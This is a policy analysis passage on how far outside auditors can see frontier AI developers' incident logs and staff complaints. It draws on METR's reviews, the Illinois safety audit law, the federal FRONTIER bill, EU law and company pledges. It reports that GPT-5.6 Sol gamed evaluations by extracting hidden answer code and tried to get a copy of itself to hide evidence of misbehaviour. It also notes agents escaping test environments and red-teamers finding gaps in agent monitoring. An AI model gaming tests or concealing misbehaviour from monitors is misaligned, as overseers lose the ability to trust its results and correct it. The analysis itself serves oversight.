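California's SB 53 partly fills this gap, though it does not mention auditors. It prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. It also prohibits large frontier developers from making such statements about how they follow their published safety frameworks. The law does not limit the ban to public statements, so on a plain reading it covers what a developer tells an auditor. But the ban exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. Many statements about complaints,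 such as a false claim that nobody had alleged retaliation, also might not concern catastrophic risk.

The penalty is also modest, at up to $1 million per violation. A developer counts as large only if its annual revenue exceeds $500 million, so a single penalty is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. The company pays it, and the law sets no penalty for the executive who signed.

False statements to auditors would matter more in Illinois because of its yearly audits. Under the Illinois Act, a lie to the auditor would be punishable only if it fell within one of the violations that carry civil penalties. Those violations don't include failures of the complaint channel, so a false assurance about complaints could be particularly hard to punish. A ban on false statements worded like California's would still not make the signatory personally liable.

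### GPT-5 and the Frontier Risk Report questionnaire

AI evaluators already rely on statements much like management representations. In August 2025, METR assessed whether OpenAI's GPT-5 could cause a catastrophe, for instance by automating AI research or copying itself to other computers and evading shutdown. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes this work as a big step forward that inspired METR to assess risk across the industry.

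METR concluded that GPT-5 was unlikely to cause a catastrophe, mainly because it lacked the necessary abilities. METR measured those abilities itself, but its argument also depended on background assumptions, so it asked OpenAI for assurances about them. One was that OpenAI knew of nothing that would lead an informed person to expect greater abilities than METR had found. Another concerned whether training had given the model a reason to disguise its written reasoning, which METR was using as evidence.

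The first of these assurances resembles the confirmation of completeness in ISA 580, since it could bring out facts that METR did not know to ask about. METR could partly test it by comparing its own results with those OpenAI reported. It had to take the assurance about training mostly on trust, because an outsider who can only question a model and read its answers can't reconstruct how the developer trained it. METR attributed the assurances to OpenAI rather than to a named executive.

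In early 2026, METR extended this approach to four companies with a questionnaire for its *Frontier Risk Report*. The companies described their models, their monitoring and the pace of their progress. METR wrote a private report for each company before the public one. The companies again vouched for the answers collectively.

METR could compare what the companies said about their models' abilities with its own tests of those models. It had less evidence for checking what they said about monitoring, except at Anthropic. According to METR's list of its work, a member of its staff spent three weeks there attacking some of the monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. A company could honestly say that it monitors its agents without knowing how easily an agent could evade the monitoring.

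### GPT-5.6 Sol and the incidents OpenAI shared

OpenAI updated its answers to key claims in the questionnaire for METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, published on 26 June 2026. It also gave METR the model's raw reasoning, benchmark scores and information about internal incidents, and had the right to review METR's text.

METR tried to measure the model's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that it completes half the time. But the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. One trick was to extract hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. The estimate therefore depended on how METR treated the cheating:

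| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given; beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR did not regard any of these figures as robust. It relied instead on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI, and concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol's software and research abilities were not far beyond its rivals'. It therefore did not believe the model could fully automate AI research. This was a reasonable judgement, but METR relied more on OpenAI's scores because its own test had failed. An auditor under AS 2805 could not substitute management's figures for a test.

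The incidents included attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR found them somewhat reassuring because OpenAI's monitoring had caught the behaviour and the company had shared it. METR argued that if the model misbehaved this openly, OpenAI would probably also detect worse tendencies, such as systematic power-seeking.

This inference holds only if the monitoring catches the worst incidents as well as the clumsy ones, and OpenAI passes on what it catches. METR warned that later models that appeared to misbehave less might only have become better at hiding it, and that checking this would require deep access to OpenAI's internal systems. METR could assess the incidents OpenAI passed on, but could not tell from them what was missing. It is not public whether METR heard about the May sighting of the message board, but whoever prepared the answers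 may not have known about it.

Some of this could later be tested. In October, one researcher from METR and one from Redwood spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents and found several new vulnerabilities. The incidents that system had caught were therefore weaker evidence about uncaught ones than they had seemed in June, though the vulnerabilities do not show that OpenAI's answers then were false.

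### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic publishes its assurances as arguments that outsiders can dispute. Its August 2026 *Risk Report* claims that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment (a tendency to act against the developer's intentions) that the company doesn't know about. METR has reviewed such reports since 2025, but the amount of evidence it had varied widely between reviews.

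For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied its draft both with and without redactions, so METR could see what would be withheld from the public. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), completed in March, found that the report generally represented its evidence clearly. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, completed in May, was more critical. It concluded that the section, part of Anthropic's February report, did not adequately support its claim that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public version.

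METR's two reviews of the August report show how much a review depends on access. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. They could judge whether the conclusions followed from the evidence as Anthropic described it, but had to trust that description. If the report left out an incident, they could not have discovered this from their material. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but requested no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

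The Next Web reported that Anthropic let a copy of its own model, Mythos 5, read internal Slack channels, documents and code to review the risk assessment. The model had wider access than METR and could in principle have found a discrepancy that METR could not. But it is a product of the company under review, and the assessment concerned whether such models can be trusted.

The November review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), was based on much more evidence, including a private version of the report and extensive other non-public data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026),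 Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that the company had supplied benchmark scores for unreleased models and estimates of progress, and had let METR interview its researchers. The interviews let METR compare management's account with what researchers told it, although both the numbers and the interviewees came from Anthropic.

Readers of the companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), have to take more on trust than METR did, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster.

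McCandlish put his name to a public description of what METR received, which is more than most developers have offered. But a list of what a company supplied does not confirm that it left out nothing relevant. None of METR's arrangements appears to have included a signed statement by a named executive that the company had disclosed every relevant incident, let alone every complaint.

### Specimen representations on complaints and incidents

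The wording below was written for this report and does not come from any standard or contract. It assumes an audit covering January to June. The chief executive, the head of safety and a director from outside management would sign it on the date of the auditor's report, after questioning the head of every team that handles complaints or incidents. They would attach a list of the people they questioned.

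| Representation | Records that would test it |
|---|---|
| "We have given you every complaint about safety, conduct or retaliation that reached us by any route, including those we closed, reclassified or settled." | The outside hotline provider's log, personnel files and notes of exit interviews |
| "We have told you of every allegation that someone altered, suppressed or misreported a test result or incident, whether or not we believe it." | Letters from former staff and their lawyers, and the original test results |
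| "The incident log includes every failure or near-failure known to us, whatever severity our staff gave it." | Raw alerts, chat messages from the weeks around known incidents, and cases in published system cards |
| "We have listed every dismissal, demotion, transfer and exit agreement that involved someone who had complained in the previous year." | Payroll and personnel records, matched to coded names in the complaint register |
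| "Since we agreed to this audit, nobody acting for us has deleted or altered a relevant record, except as listed." | Deletion logs, ticket histories and the digital fingerprints of files |
| "We have listed every relevant record and person we kept from you, with our reasons." | References in other files to missing documents, the law firm's index and staff interviews |

A developer that can't truthfully sign a written representation should reword it. ISA 580 gives the example of a company that has supplied all relevant information except what a fire destroyed. The auditor can accept such a letter as reliable, but must still consider how the loss affects the audit opinion. A developer could write that its log is complete except for alerts before 2 April, which its software had deleted. The auditor would then know which period to investigate by other means.

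## Access rights in law

A developer that withholds a file from an auditor, or refuses to sign a representation letter, breaks no law unless a statute requires it to cooperate. Illinois became the first US state to require safety audits of frontier AI developers when Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The act gives auditors a right of access but does not specify whether that right covers complaints and incident logs.

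### The Illinois audit clause

From 1 January 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies as large, a large frontier developer must hire a third party every year to audit its compliance. The developer chooses the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result.

The text published by the Illinois General Assembly gives the auditor a right to "all materials reasonably necessary" for its work. These include unredacted versions of whatever the developer publishes under the Act, such as its safety framework and its reports on new models. An incident log is not among these published documents, so the auditor would have to show that the log is reasonably necessary.

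The clause covers only materials, and the Act does not expressly oblige the developer to make staff available for interviews. An auditor could argue that it needs such interviews to meet the generally accepted auditing standards that the Act requires. The clause also doesn't specify who must grant access. The developer surely must, but an outside hotline provider could reasonably doubt that the Act obliges it to hand over its own log.

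Developers may impose security conditions to protect trade secrets, confidential business information, cybersecurity, national security or public safety. They can require the auditor to read records on their premises, promise confidentiality, and accept limits on taking notes or making copies. These conditions affect how the auditor sees a record, so a developer can't use them to withhold a necessary record altogether. However, the Act does not require the conditions to be reasonable. An auditor who may not take notes can hardly match 31 hotline contacts against 22 legal files, or document its evidence as auditing standards require. A fairer condition would let the auditor take notes that stay on the developer's premises.

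In its report, the auditor must state whether the developer has substantially complied, explain any material deviations, assess the developer's internal controls in detail, and describe the audit methods and the nature of the information reviewed. The Act doesn't expressly require the auditor to list what the developer refused to show.

The developer must keep an unredacted copy of the report for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years. This duty does not cover the underlying alerts and tickets. The Act also sets no deadline for finishing the report. The duties to have a framework and to hire an auditor begin on the same day, so an auditor who started in January 2028 would have almost no period of compliance to examine.

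Under the Illinois statute, within 30 days of receiving an audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. If officials ask for access to the report, the developer may still redact it. Law firms describe these rules differently. Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law* matches the statute in describing redacted reports, but National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* describes developers sharing full reports with the state.

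The Act also exempts from public-records requests any unredacted reports and auditors' working papers that the state holds. Legislators may therefore have expected officials to obtain some of these documents by other means, such as a lawsuit. But the Act does not guarantee anyone outside the company and its auditor access to the full text.

A developer may redact only what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with the law, and it must describe and justify what it removes. A finding that managers ignored complaints should normally stay in the public version, because embarrassment is not a valid reason for redaction. If a developer removed such a finding by calling it a trade secret, officials would have trouble detecting the improper redaction from the redacted copy.

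### Are complaints and incident logs "reasonably necessary"?

The records an auditor needs depend on the scope of the audit, which lawyers have described differently. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* describes an audit of compliance with the Illinois law, and National Law Review's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* refers to substantial compliance with the Act. If they are right, the auditor must check the complaint channel that the Act requires, which means it needs the complaint register. The article that described full reports going to the state instead describes audits of compliance with the safety framework, which would give the auditor a weaker claim to the register.

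The statute's wording falls between these descriptions. The audit covers "the requirements of this Section", meaning Section 10, which contains the rules on the framework, the reports on new models, the regular summaries of risk from internal use, and the ban on false statements about catastrophic risk. Incident reporting is in Section 15 and the complaint channel is in Section 20. The access clause refers to materials published under "this Act", so the drafters seem to have distinguished between the section and the whole law. A court would probably give weight to that difference.

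#### Incident logs

On this reading, auditors still have a strong claim to incident logs. A developer must describe in its framework how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, and it must follow that framework. To check how well staff identify these incidents, the auditor also needs the alerts and tickets that staff judged not critical.

Section 17 of the Act also supports the claim. It lets a developer comply with an equivalent federal law instead, but only if that law requires independent audits of the developer's risk assessments and "critical safety incident reporting". The audit requirements must be at least substantially equivalent to those in Illinois, which suggests that the Illinois audit covers incident reporting at least to some extent.

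An auditor could ask for an index of the developer's whole log, then read the full records of a random sample and of the events closest to the legal definition of a critical safety incident. A developer could object that a log of 5,000 minor events might seem mostly irrelevant, because the framework concerns only catastrophic risks and most critical safety incidents under the Act involve death, injury or other serious harm. That is a fair reason not to have the auditor read every transcript, but it doesn't justify withholding the index.

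#### Complaints

The case for access to complaints is weaker, because the duty to have a complaint channel falls outside Section 10. But the access clause depends on what the auditor needs, not on which section led the developer to create a record. Suppose a framework requires staff to stop a test whenever an agent probes external machines. An engineer's complaint that his manager kept a test running after such a probe would be evidence that the developer broke Section 10, even though it arrived through a channel that Section 20 governs.

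The auditor also has to assess internal controls. COSO's *Internal Control – Integrated Framework*, which many American companies use for their financial controls, treats whistleblower hotlines as part of good internal communication. An auditor could reasonably conclude that it can't assess a developer's controls without knowing whether staff use the hotline and what happens when they do.

A developer might accept this argument but offer access only to complaints about the framework. The auditor could answer that it needs the full register of complaints, with names replaced by codes, to check how the developer sorted them. It would have less reason to demand the full files on complaints about matters such as holiday pay.

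Retaliation claims raise both issues. In the earlier invented example, an engineer got a poor review after refusing to sign off a safety test. The auditor may not have to decide whether the company unlawfully punished her, which is a question under Section 20. But Section 10 covers whether managers pressed staff to approve a test contrary to the framework, and her file may be the best evidence on that question.

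The auditor's access also depends on how the developer writes its framework. If the developer promises a written review of every safeguard failure within seven days, the records of all safeguard failures are plainly necessary. If it promises "appropriate review", it can argue for showing far fewer. The Act lists ten topics that a framework must cover but leaves most of the detail to the developer, which can therefore reduce an auditor's access by promising less.

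### Who settles a disagreement

The Act does not appoint anyone to decide what is reasonably necessary. The auditor makes the first judgement, but the developer has the records. If the developer refuses to provide them, the auditor can qualify its conclusion or withdraw, as financial auditors do. It can also cite the Act's requirement to follow generally accepted auditing standards.

A developer could reply that those standards were written for financial audits. Bramwell (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, argues that the Act requires an audit from a profession that does not exist. If so, safety auditors have no customary practice that could settle what an auditor needs.

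An auditor cannot sue under the Act, which creates no private right of action, but may be able to sue under its contract. Only the attorney general can seek the civil penalties, which are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The Act's list of violations does not include refusing access, but it does include failing to have an audit "as required", so the attorney general could argue that an audit done without the necessary records does not meet the requirement.

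The attorney general would first have to hear about the refusal. The auditor's report may not mention it, and the auditor may have signed a confidentiality agreement and may want the developer to hire it again the next year. The Act's whistleblower section protects certain employees of the developer, but not its auditor. Most disputes will therefore probably end in a private compromise between the developer and the auditor it pays. The attorney general could strengthen the auditor's position before 2028 by publishing a view on which records auditors should see.

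### The federal bill

The main U.S. federal proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925), which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in the House on 23 July 2026. It would create two kinds of audit.

The first would apply to developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending on AI development over three years. An independent auditor would check every year whether the developer had followed its framework. The audit would be narrower than the Illinois audit but would come with a wider right of access. The auditor would get timely access to all "materials, records, personnel, systems" and other information reasonably necessary for the work. It could therefore claim a right to read a ticket and to interview the responder who graded it.

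Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending would also have to hire an independent verification organisation, a private assessor licensed by the Department of Commerce. The assessor would judge whether the framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards were good enough, and whether the developer followed them. A developer could therefore not limit the assessment by making vague promises, because the assessor would count vagueness against it. Regulations would also set minimum requirements for every framework.

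The assessor's rights are also more specific than an Illinois auditor's. The developer must give access on request, and any security conditions it sets must be reasonable and narrowly tailored. The assessor must report at least every six months and describe any material limitation on scope, access or information. The assessor sends the report to the Department of Commerce and the developer at the same time. The department and the US attorney general can then ask for the unredacted report and supporting materials.

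These provisions would make a refusal visible and costly. The assessor could refer it to the attorney general, who could ask a court to order compliance and impose a penalty of up to $1 million per day for each violation. A developer that withheld an incident log for 30 days could owe up to $30 million. In Illinois, the penalty for a first violation would be at most $1 million, and would apply only if the attorney general persuaded a court that the developer had failed to obtain the required audit.

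The bill does not mention complaint registers, and none of the nine sections described in the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) deals with whistleblowers. To see complaint records, an assessor would have to argue that it cannot judge governance without knowing whether staff warnings reach the people who decide on releases. This argument seems stronger than any available in Illinois, because the bill requires the assessor to judge the governance itself.

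Incident logs would be easier to obtain. Unlike the Illinois Act, the bill counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident even if nobody dies or gets hurt. An auditor checking how a developer identifies such incidents would almost certainly need records of agents that escaped their test environments.

If a catastrophic risk materialised, people could sue a licensed assessor only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct. This protection might attract firms to a risky business, but it also weakens one incentive to pursue missing records. An assessor could still lose its licence if it failed to follow its approved plan or missed serious weaknesses, and that threat partly replaces the incentive.

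Industry groups have resisted this kind of access. In the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, Patrick Hedger of NetChoice, a trade association, said that an earlier proposal's audits and data-sharing requirements could put trade secrets and private records at risk. The July text addresses much of the danger of theft by letting developers keep records on their premises and restrict copying, but it would not satisfy a company that does not want outsiders to read the records at all.

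#### Where the bill stands

The bill had not become law by December 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that it was referred to two House committees the day it was introduced. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. Any bill not passed before the new Congress begins in January lapses and has to be reintroduced.

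Democrats will then control both chambers of Congress, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, write that it is unclear what form AI legislation will take. Crowell & Moring (2026), in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, reports support in both parties for mandatory safety frameworks but expects divided government to make the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

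The bill could also affect the Illinois audits. As introduced, it would have barred states from imposing new obligations on developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting. Trahan's summary listed the Illinois Act among the laws the clause targeted. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that on 19 November Trahan released an outline of a rewrite that would let more protective state laws survive. The full text of the rewrite was not yet public at the end of November.

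It may be hard to decide which law protects people more. The Illinois audit covers false statements about catastrophic risk and the federal compliance audit does not, but the federal auditor could interview staff. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) lists as an open question who would decide which law is more protective. If a court compared the laws clause by clause, Illinois auditors might gain the federal right to interview staff and keep their broader scope, but if it compared the audit provisions as a whole, one law's provisions would displace the other's.

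### Audit duties that California and New York dropped

The Illinois clause closely resembles wording that other states had considered. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required a yearly audit of compliance with "the requirements of this section" and given the auditor access to unredacted materials as necessary. Illinois kept the reference to the section and widened access to all reasonably necessary materials.

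Neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act, as passed, gives outside auditors a right to see a developer's incident records. A summer 2025 version of SB 53 would have required yearly independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed the requirement before the final vote that year. The RAISE Act also initially included a yearly audit, which was not in the bill the legislature passed.

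California's later legislation on AI auditors has dealt mostly with the auditors themselves. AB 1405, in its 2025 version, would have made AI auditors enrol with a state agency before doing audits that state law requires, and let the public report misconduct by them. SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify developers. Applicants for this role would have had to explain how they would ensure that developers disclosed incident reports to them. Developers could have avoided this disclosure by not seeking certification, but they would then have gone without the legal protection that certification offered.

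Rules about auditors' competence and honesty are useful, but they don't oblige developers to open their files.

### Powers of the European Commission

In the European Union, the strongest right to an AI developer's records belongs to a regulator, the European Commission. Article 91 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission demand the documentation that the Act requires from providers of general-purpose models, plus any additional information it needs to assess compliance. The Commission could use this power to obtain an incident log, and probably complaints about risks that the provider must manage. It must state the purpose of its request and specify what it wants, so, like an auditor, it would have difficulty requesting records it does not know about.

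Article 92 of the EU AI Act allows the Commission to evaluate a model when the information it has gathered is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks. The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation and can demand access to the model, including its source code. The article does not give those experts a right to interview staff or search complaint files. An expert could therefore find that a safeguard fails without learning whether an employee had warned about it.

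The Commission has been able to enforce these powers since August 2026. If a provider intentionally or negligently refuses, or supplies misleading information, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in turnover, the maximum would be $600 million.

The EU's voluntary Code of Practice gives private evaluators a role mainly in testing models. Developers that sign it agree to use independent external evaluators in many cases and to give them suitable access to the model, but not to undergo a yearly audit of the whole company.

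### Three older models

Laws in other fields show how a legislature or regulator could write a stronger right.

#### Company auditors in Britain

Section 499 of the UK Companies Act 2006 gives the auditor of a company's accounts access to its books, accounts and vouchers at all times. The auditor can also require information or explanations from the company's officers and employees, anyone who holds its books, and its British subsidiaries and their staff. This applies to people who have since left if they held their position at the time in question.

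The section entitles the auditor to whatever information "he thinks necessary" for the audit, which gives the auditor's judgement more weight than the Illinois Act does. A company that disagreed would have to argue that the auditor could not honestly think a record necessary, which is much harder than arguing that the record is not reasonably necessary. However, nobody has to disclose legally privileged information.

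A person who fails to answer an auditor without delay commits an offence, unless answering was not reasonably practicable. The maximum fine is £1,000, far less than the penalty for deliberately misleading an auditor. Section 498 probably gives companies a stronger reason to cooperate. It requires an auditor that did not get all the information and explanations it needed to say so in its report, which lenders and investors read.

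The section also bars prosecutors from using a person's answers to an auditor against them in a criminal case, unless the charge is misleading the auditor. Under a similar rule, an engineer who closed an alert too quickly would have less to fear from an auditor's questions, though their employer could still discipline them.

#### Auditors of large online platforms

Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms and search engines to have a yearly independent audit at their own expense. The company must give the auditor access to all relevant data and premises and answer oral and written questions, and it must not hamper or unduly influence the audit. The Commission's 2023 regulation on these audits sets more detailed requirements, including access to staff, computer systems and documents on internal controls.

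The audit covers the duties that the law imposes on platforms, including the duty to run a system for users' complaints. The auditor has to check whether the platform handles complaints properly, which gives it a direct reason to see complaint records. Illinois could give auditors the same basis for seeing staff complaints by changing "this Section" to "this Act" in its audit clause.

Auditors who cannot examine part of the company's compliance must explain why in the report. The company may remove confidential information from the published version but must send the complete report to the Commission. The Commission can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for breaching these duties.

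#### Assessors under Federal Trade Commission orders

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, often settles privacy and security cases by ordering a company to hire an independent assessor for up to 20 years. Its 2021 order against the video-call company Zoom, typical of the newer ones, requires Zoom to give the assessor all relevant information and material in its possession, custody or control, except where it has a reasonable claim of privilege. Zoom must also disclose all material facts and not misrepresent any.

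Because of the duty to disclose material facts, a company could violate an order by staying silent about a serious breach, even if it answered every question truthfully. The orders also forbid findings that rely primarily on management's assertions. A company that violates an order faces civil penalties of more than $50,000 per violation, and each day of a continuing failure counts as a separate violation.

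An earlier case suggests why such detail is useful. Since 2012, an FTC order had required Facebook to have an assessor. The audit firm PwC found that Facebook's privacy controls had worked effectively from February 2015 to February 2017, even though Facebook had learned in December 2015 that the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on its users. PwC may have worked properly within its remit, but readers of its assessment would not have learned of one of the most serious failures of the period.

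### The laws compared

In the table, "people" means an express right to question staff or others.

| Law | Who has the right | Records | People | Exceptions and conditions | Penalty for refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois Act | Yearly auditor | Materials reasonably necessary for the audit | None | Security conditions; no mention of privilege | None listed for refusal itself; up to $1 million for failing to have the required audit, then up to $3 million |
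| FRONTIER Act (July 2026 bill) | Yearly auditor, plus a licensed assessor at the largest developers | Records, systems and other information reasonably necessary | Personnel | Security conditions, which must be narrowly tailored for licensed assessors | Up to $1 million per violation per day; court order to comply |
| EU AI Act, Articles 91 and 92 | European Commission; experts it appoints can evaluate the model | Documentation, other information needed to assess compliance, and the model | None | The Commission must state the purpose of a request for information | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
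| UK Companies Act, section 499 | Auditor of accounts | Books, accounts and vouchers at all times | Current and former officers and employees; anyone holding the books | Legal privilege | Fine of up to £1,000 |
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 37 | Yearly auditor of a very large platform or search engine | All relevant data, and entry to premises | The company must answer oral and written questions | Auditor's duty of confidentiality | Up to 6% of worldwide turnover |
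| FTC orders | Independent assessor | All relevant information and material | Usually none, but the company must disclose all material facts | Reasonable claims of privilege | More than $50,000 per violation, counted daily if it continues |

These rights would produce different results if, for example, an anonymous caller said that someone had changed a test result and the compliance team closed the report without opening a file. An Illinois auditor could ask for relevant materials, but the developer may have none, and the auditor would have no express right to question the team. An auditor with a right like the British one could require an explanation from the person who closed the report, even if that person had left the company. Under an order like Zoom's, the developer would have to disclose the allegation without being asked, if it was material and the company still knew about it.

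## Access rights in contracts and company commitments

The Illinois audits will not begin until 2028 and the federal bill has not passed, so in 2026 most outsiders who examine American AI developers from the inside do so under contracts with them. Several of these contracts follow from promises that chief executives made in September, after the summer's break-ins. An evaluator would struggle to enforce such a promise in court but can enforce a contract, so its enforceable rights depend on how much of the promise the contract includes.

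### The clauses that matter most

An auditor whose contract offers "deep access" may still learn very little about a developer's failures, depending largely on which records the contract lists. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), outside assessors got access by default to models the company meant to release, and got non-public information only when an evaluation required it. Under a contract like that, an auditor has no right to see an incident log or a complaint register unless the contract names them.

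A developer that picks the interviewees can leave out critics, and it may also want to approve the members of the auditor's team. It could reasonably reject someone about to join a rival, but it could also reject a specialist who criticised its last incident review. A fair contract would limit objections to grounds such as a conflict of interest or a failed security check, and require the developer to state its grounds in writing.

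Contracts need to limit the grounds on which a developer can withhold records. An exception for "security risk" could cover almost any incident transcript, because a record of an agent escaping containment, for example, also shows how to do it. A narrower clause would let the developer withhold the method of escape, but not the date, the severity or how staff responded.

A right to review a report before publication can let the developer correct facts, remove secrets or veto the report. A developer that can end the contract at any time may be able to prevent publication without a veto. The companies in METR's *Frontier Risk Report* pilot could withdraw without any public announcement. Published information about OpenAI's November arrangements does not appear to specify who may end them early or whether the evaluator could tell the public if that happened.

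OpenAI offers all its assessors compensation, in money or free use of its models, though some decline it. It says that payment never depends on the result. METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, though companies have given it access and tokens, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. Refusing money removes only one source of pressure. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

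### What the companies promised

Anthropic made the broadest pledge, in September 2026. Evaluators embedded at the company would have access comparable to an employee's and could observe training, speak with staff and examine how it builds and deploys its models, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Amodei also said that external evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control".

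Anthropic chose Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leading the work. When it announced this, Anthropic was still working out what evaluators could see and how they would report. It will pay Accenture directly, and is discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money. According to Tom's Guide, Anthropic and Accenture had announced a partnership in December 2025 and share a business group. Each company plans to spend at least $1 billion on AI safety over five years. If Faculty's team found that Anthropic's managers had ignored complaints, the finding would embarrass one of Accenture's business partners.

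Anthropic's pledge covers conversations with staff but does not specifically mention incident logs or complaints. Employee-like access is a fairly good standard for incident records, since many engineers can read tickets and chat channels. It works poorly for complaints because ordinary employees cannot see them, so a developer could meet the standard without showing an evaluator the complaint register.

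Altman matched the pledge on 12 September and promised "employee-like access". Later that month, OpenAI set out principles under which developers and assessors would agree on scope and access before testing. Assessors would control their findings, and developers would protect sensitive information. Agreeing on scope in advance is normal in auditing, but it lets the developer refuse a scope it dislikes. Mikita Balesni, one of the three safety researchers OpenAI later dismissed, wrote in a statement quoted by thezvi that he had watched external auditors negotiate for small improvements in access. He said he asked colleagues why they were having these conversations at all, given Altman's promise, and nobody had a good answer.

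#### The White House Accord

At the end of September, President Trump and leading AI executives signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Independent evaluation is one of its four safety measures, but Reuters reported that the text does not specify how evaluators should do it. A developer could therefore comply without letting an auditor read complaints, see incident logs or interview anyone. Trump has called the accord "morally binding", but the oversight it describes is voluntary.

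The accord is a much easier standard to meet than Altman's September pledge. When OpenAI announced its evaluators in November, it wrote that the work supported its commitment under the accord to "independent assessments of our safety controls", as quoted by ITPro. It did not mention the pledge, and thezvi took the omission as a sign that the company was backing away from it.

#### The evaluators' open letter

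Evaluators set out their minimum conditions in a public letter in September. More than 200 researchers have signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton. The signatories ask for independent control of findings, broad access to AI companies and protection from retaliation. They also argue that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess, a condition Accenture does not seem to meet.

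The request for control of findings probably matters most, because an evaluator with that control can at least tell readers if its access was poor. Each contract's definition of "broad access" would determine whether that access includes complaints.

On 29 September, Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, argued that tests of finished models could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development, and that evaluators therefore need "employee-equivalent access". Seven weeks later, it accepted considerably less access from OpenAI.

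### What OpenAI agreed in November

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. The table follows OpenAI's descriptions, as quoted by thezvi.

| Assessor | Subject | Records of incidents or misbehaviour | Conversations with staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Flagged behaviours, monitoring systems and records of interventions in training | Researchers who can provide context |
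| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Monitoring records and samples of the model's behaviour from that run | Not mentioned |
| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Test results and data on model behaviour, but no incident log | Researchers who can provide context |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Not mentioned | OpenAI's researchers are the main audience for its findings |

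Staff complaints do not appear in any of the four descriptions. thezvi points out that none of the assessments will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. An auditor would most need complaints to answer that kind of question.

METR's arrangement with OpenAI is quite strong but covers only one reinforcement learning run, a form of training in which a model attempts tasks and gets rewards for success. Within that run, METR will set its own priorities and look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed. It can therefore test directly whether OpenAI's monitoring records are complete by comparing them with its own findings. Incidents outside the run are excluded. METR had also asked to analyse internal incidents, and OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed scope was "less expansive" than METR's proposal. The two have provisionally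 agreed on a broader assessment of monitoring, but not yet on its scope.

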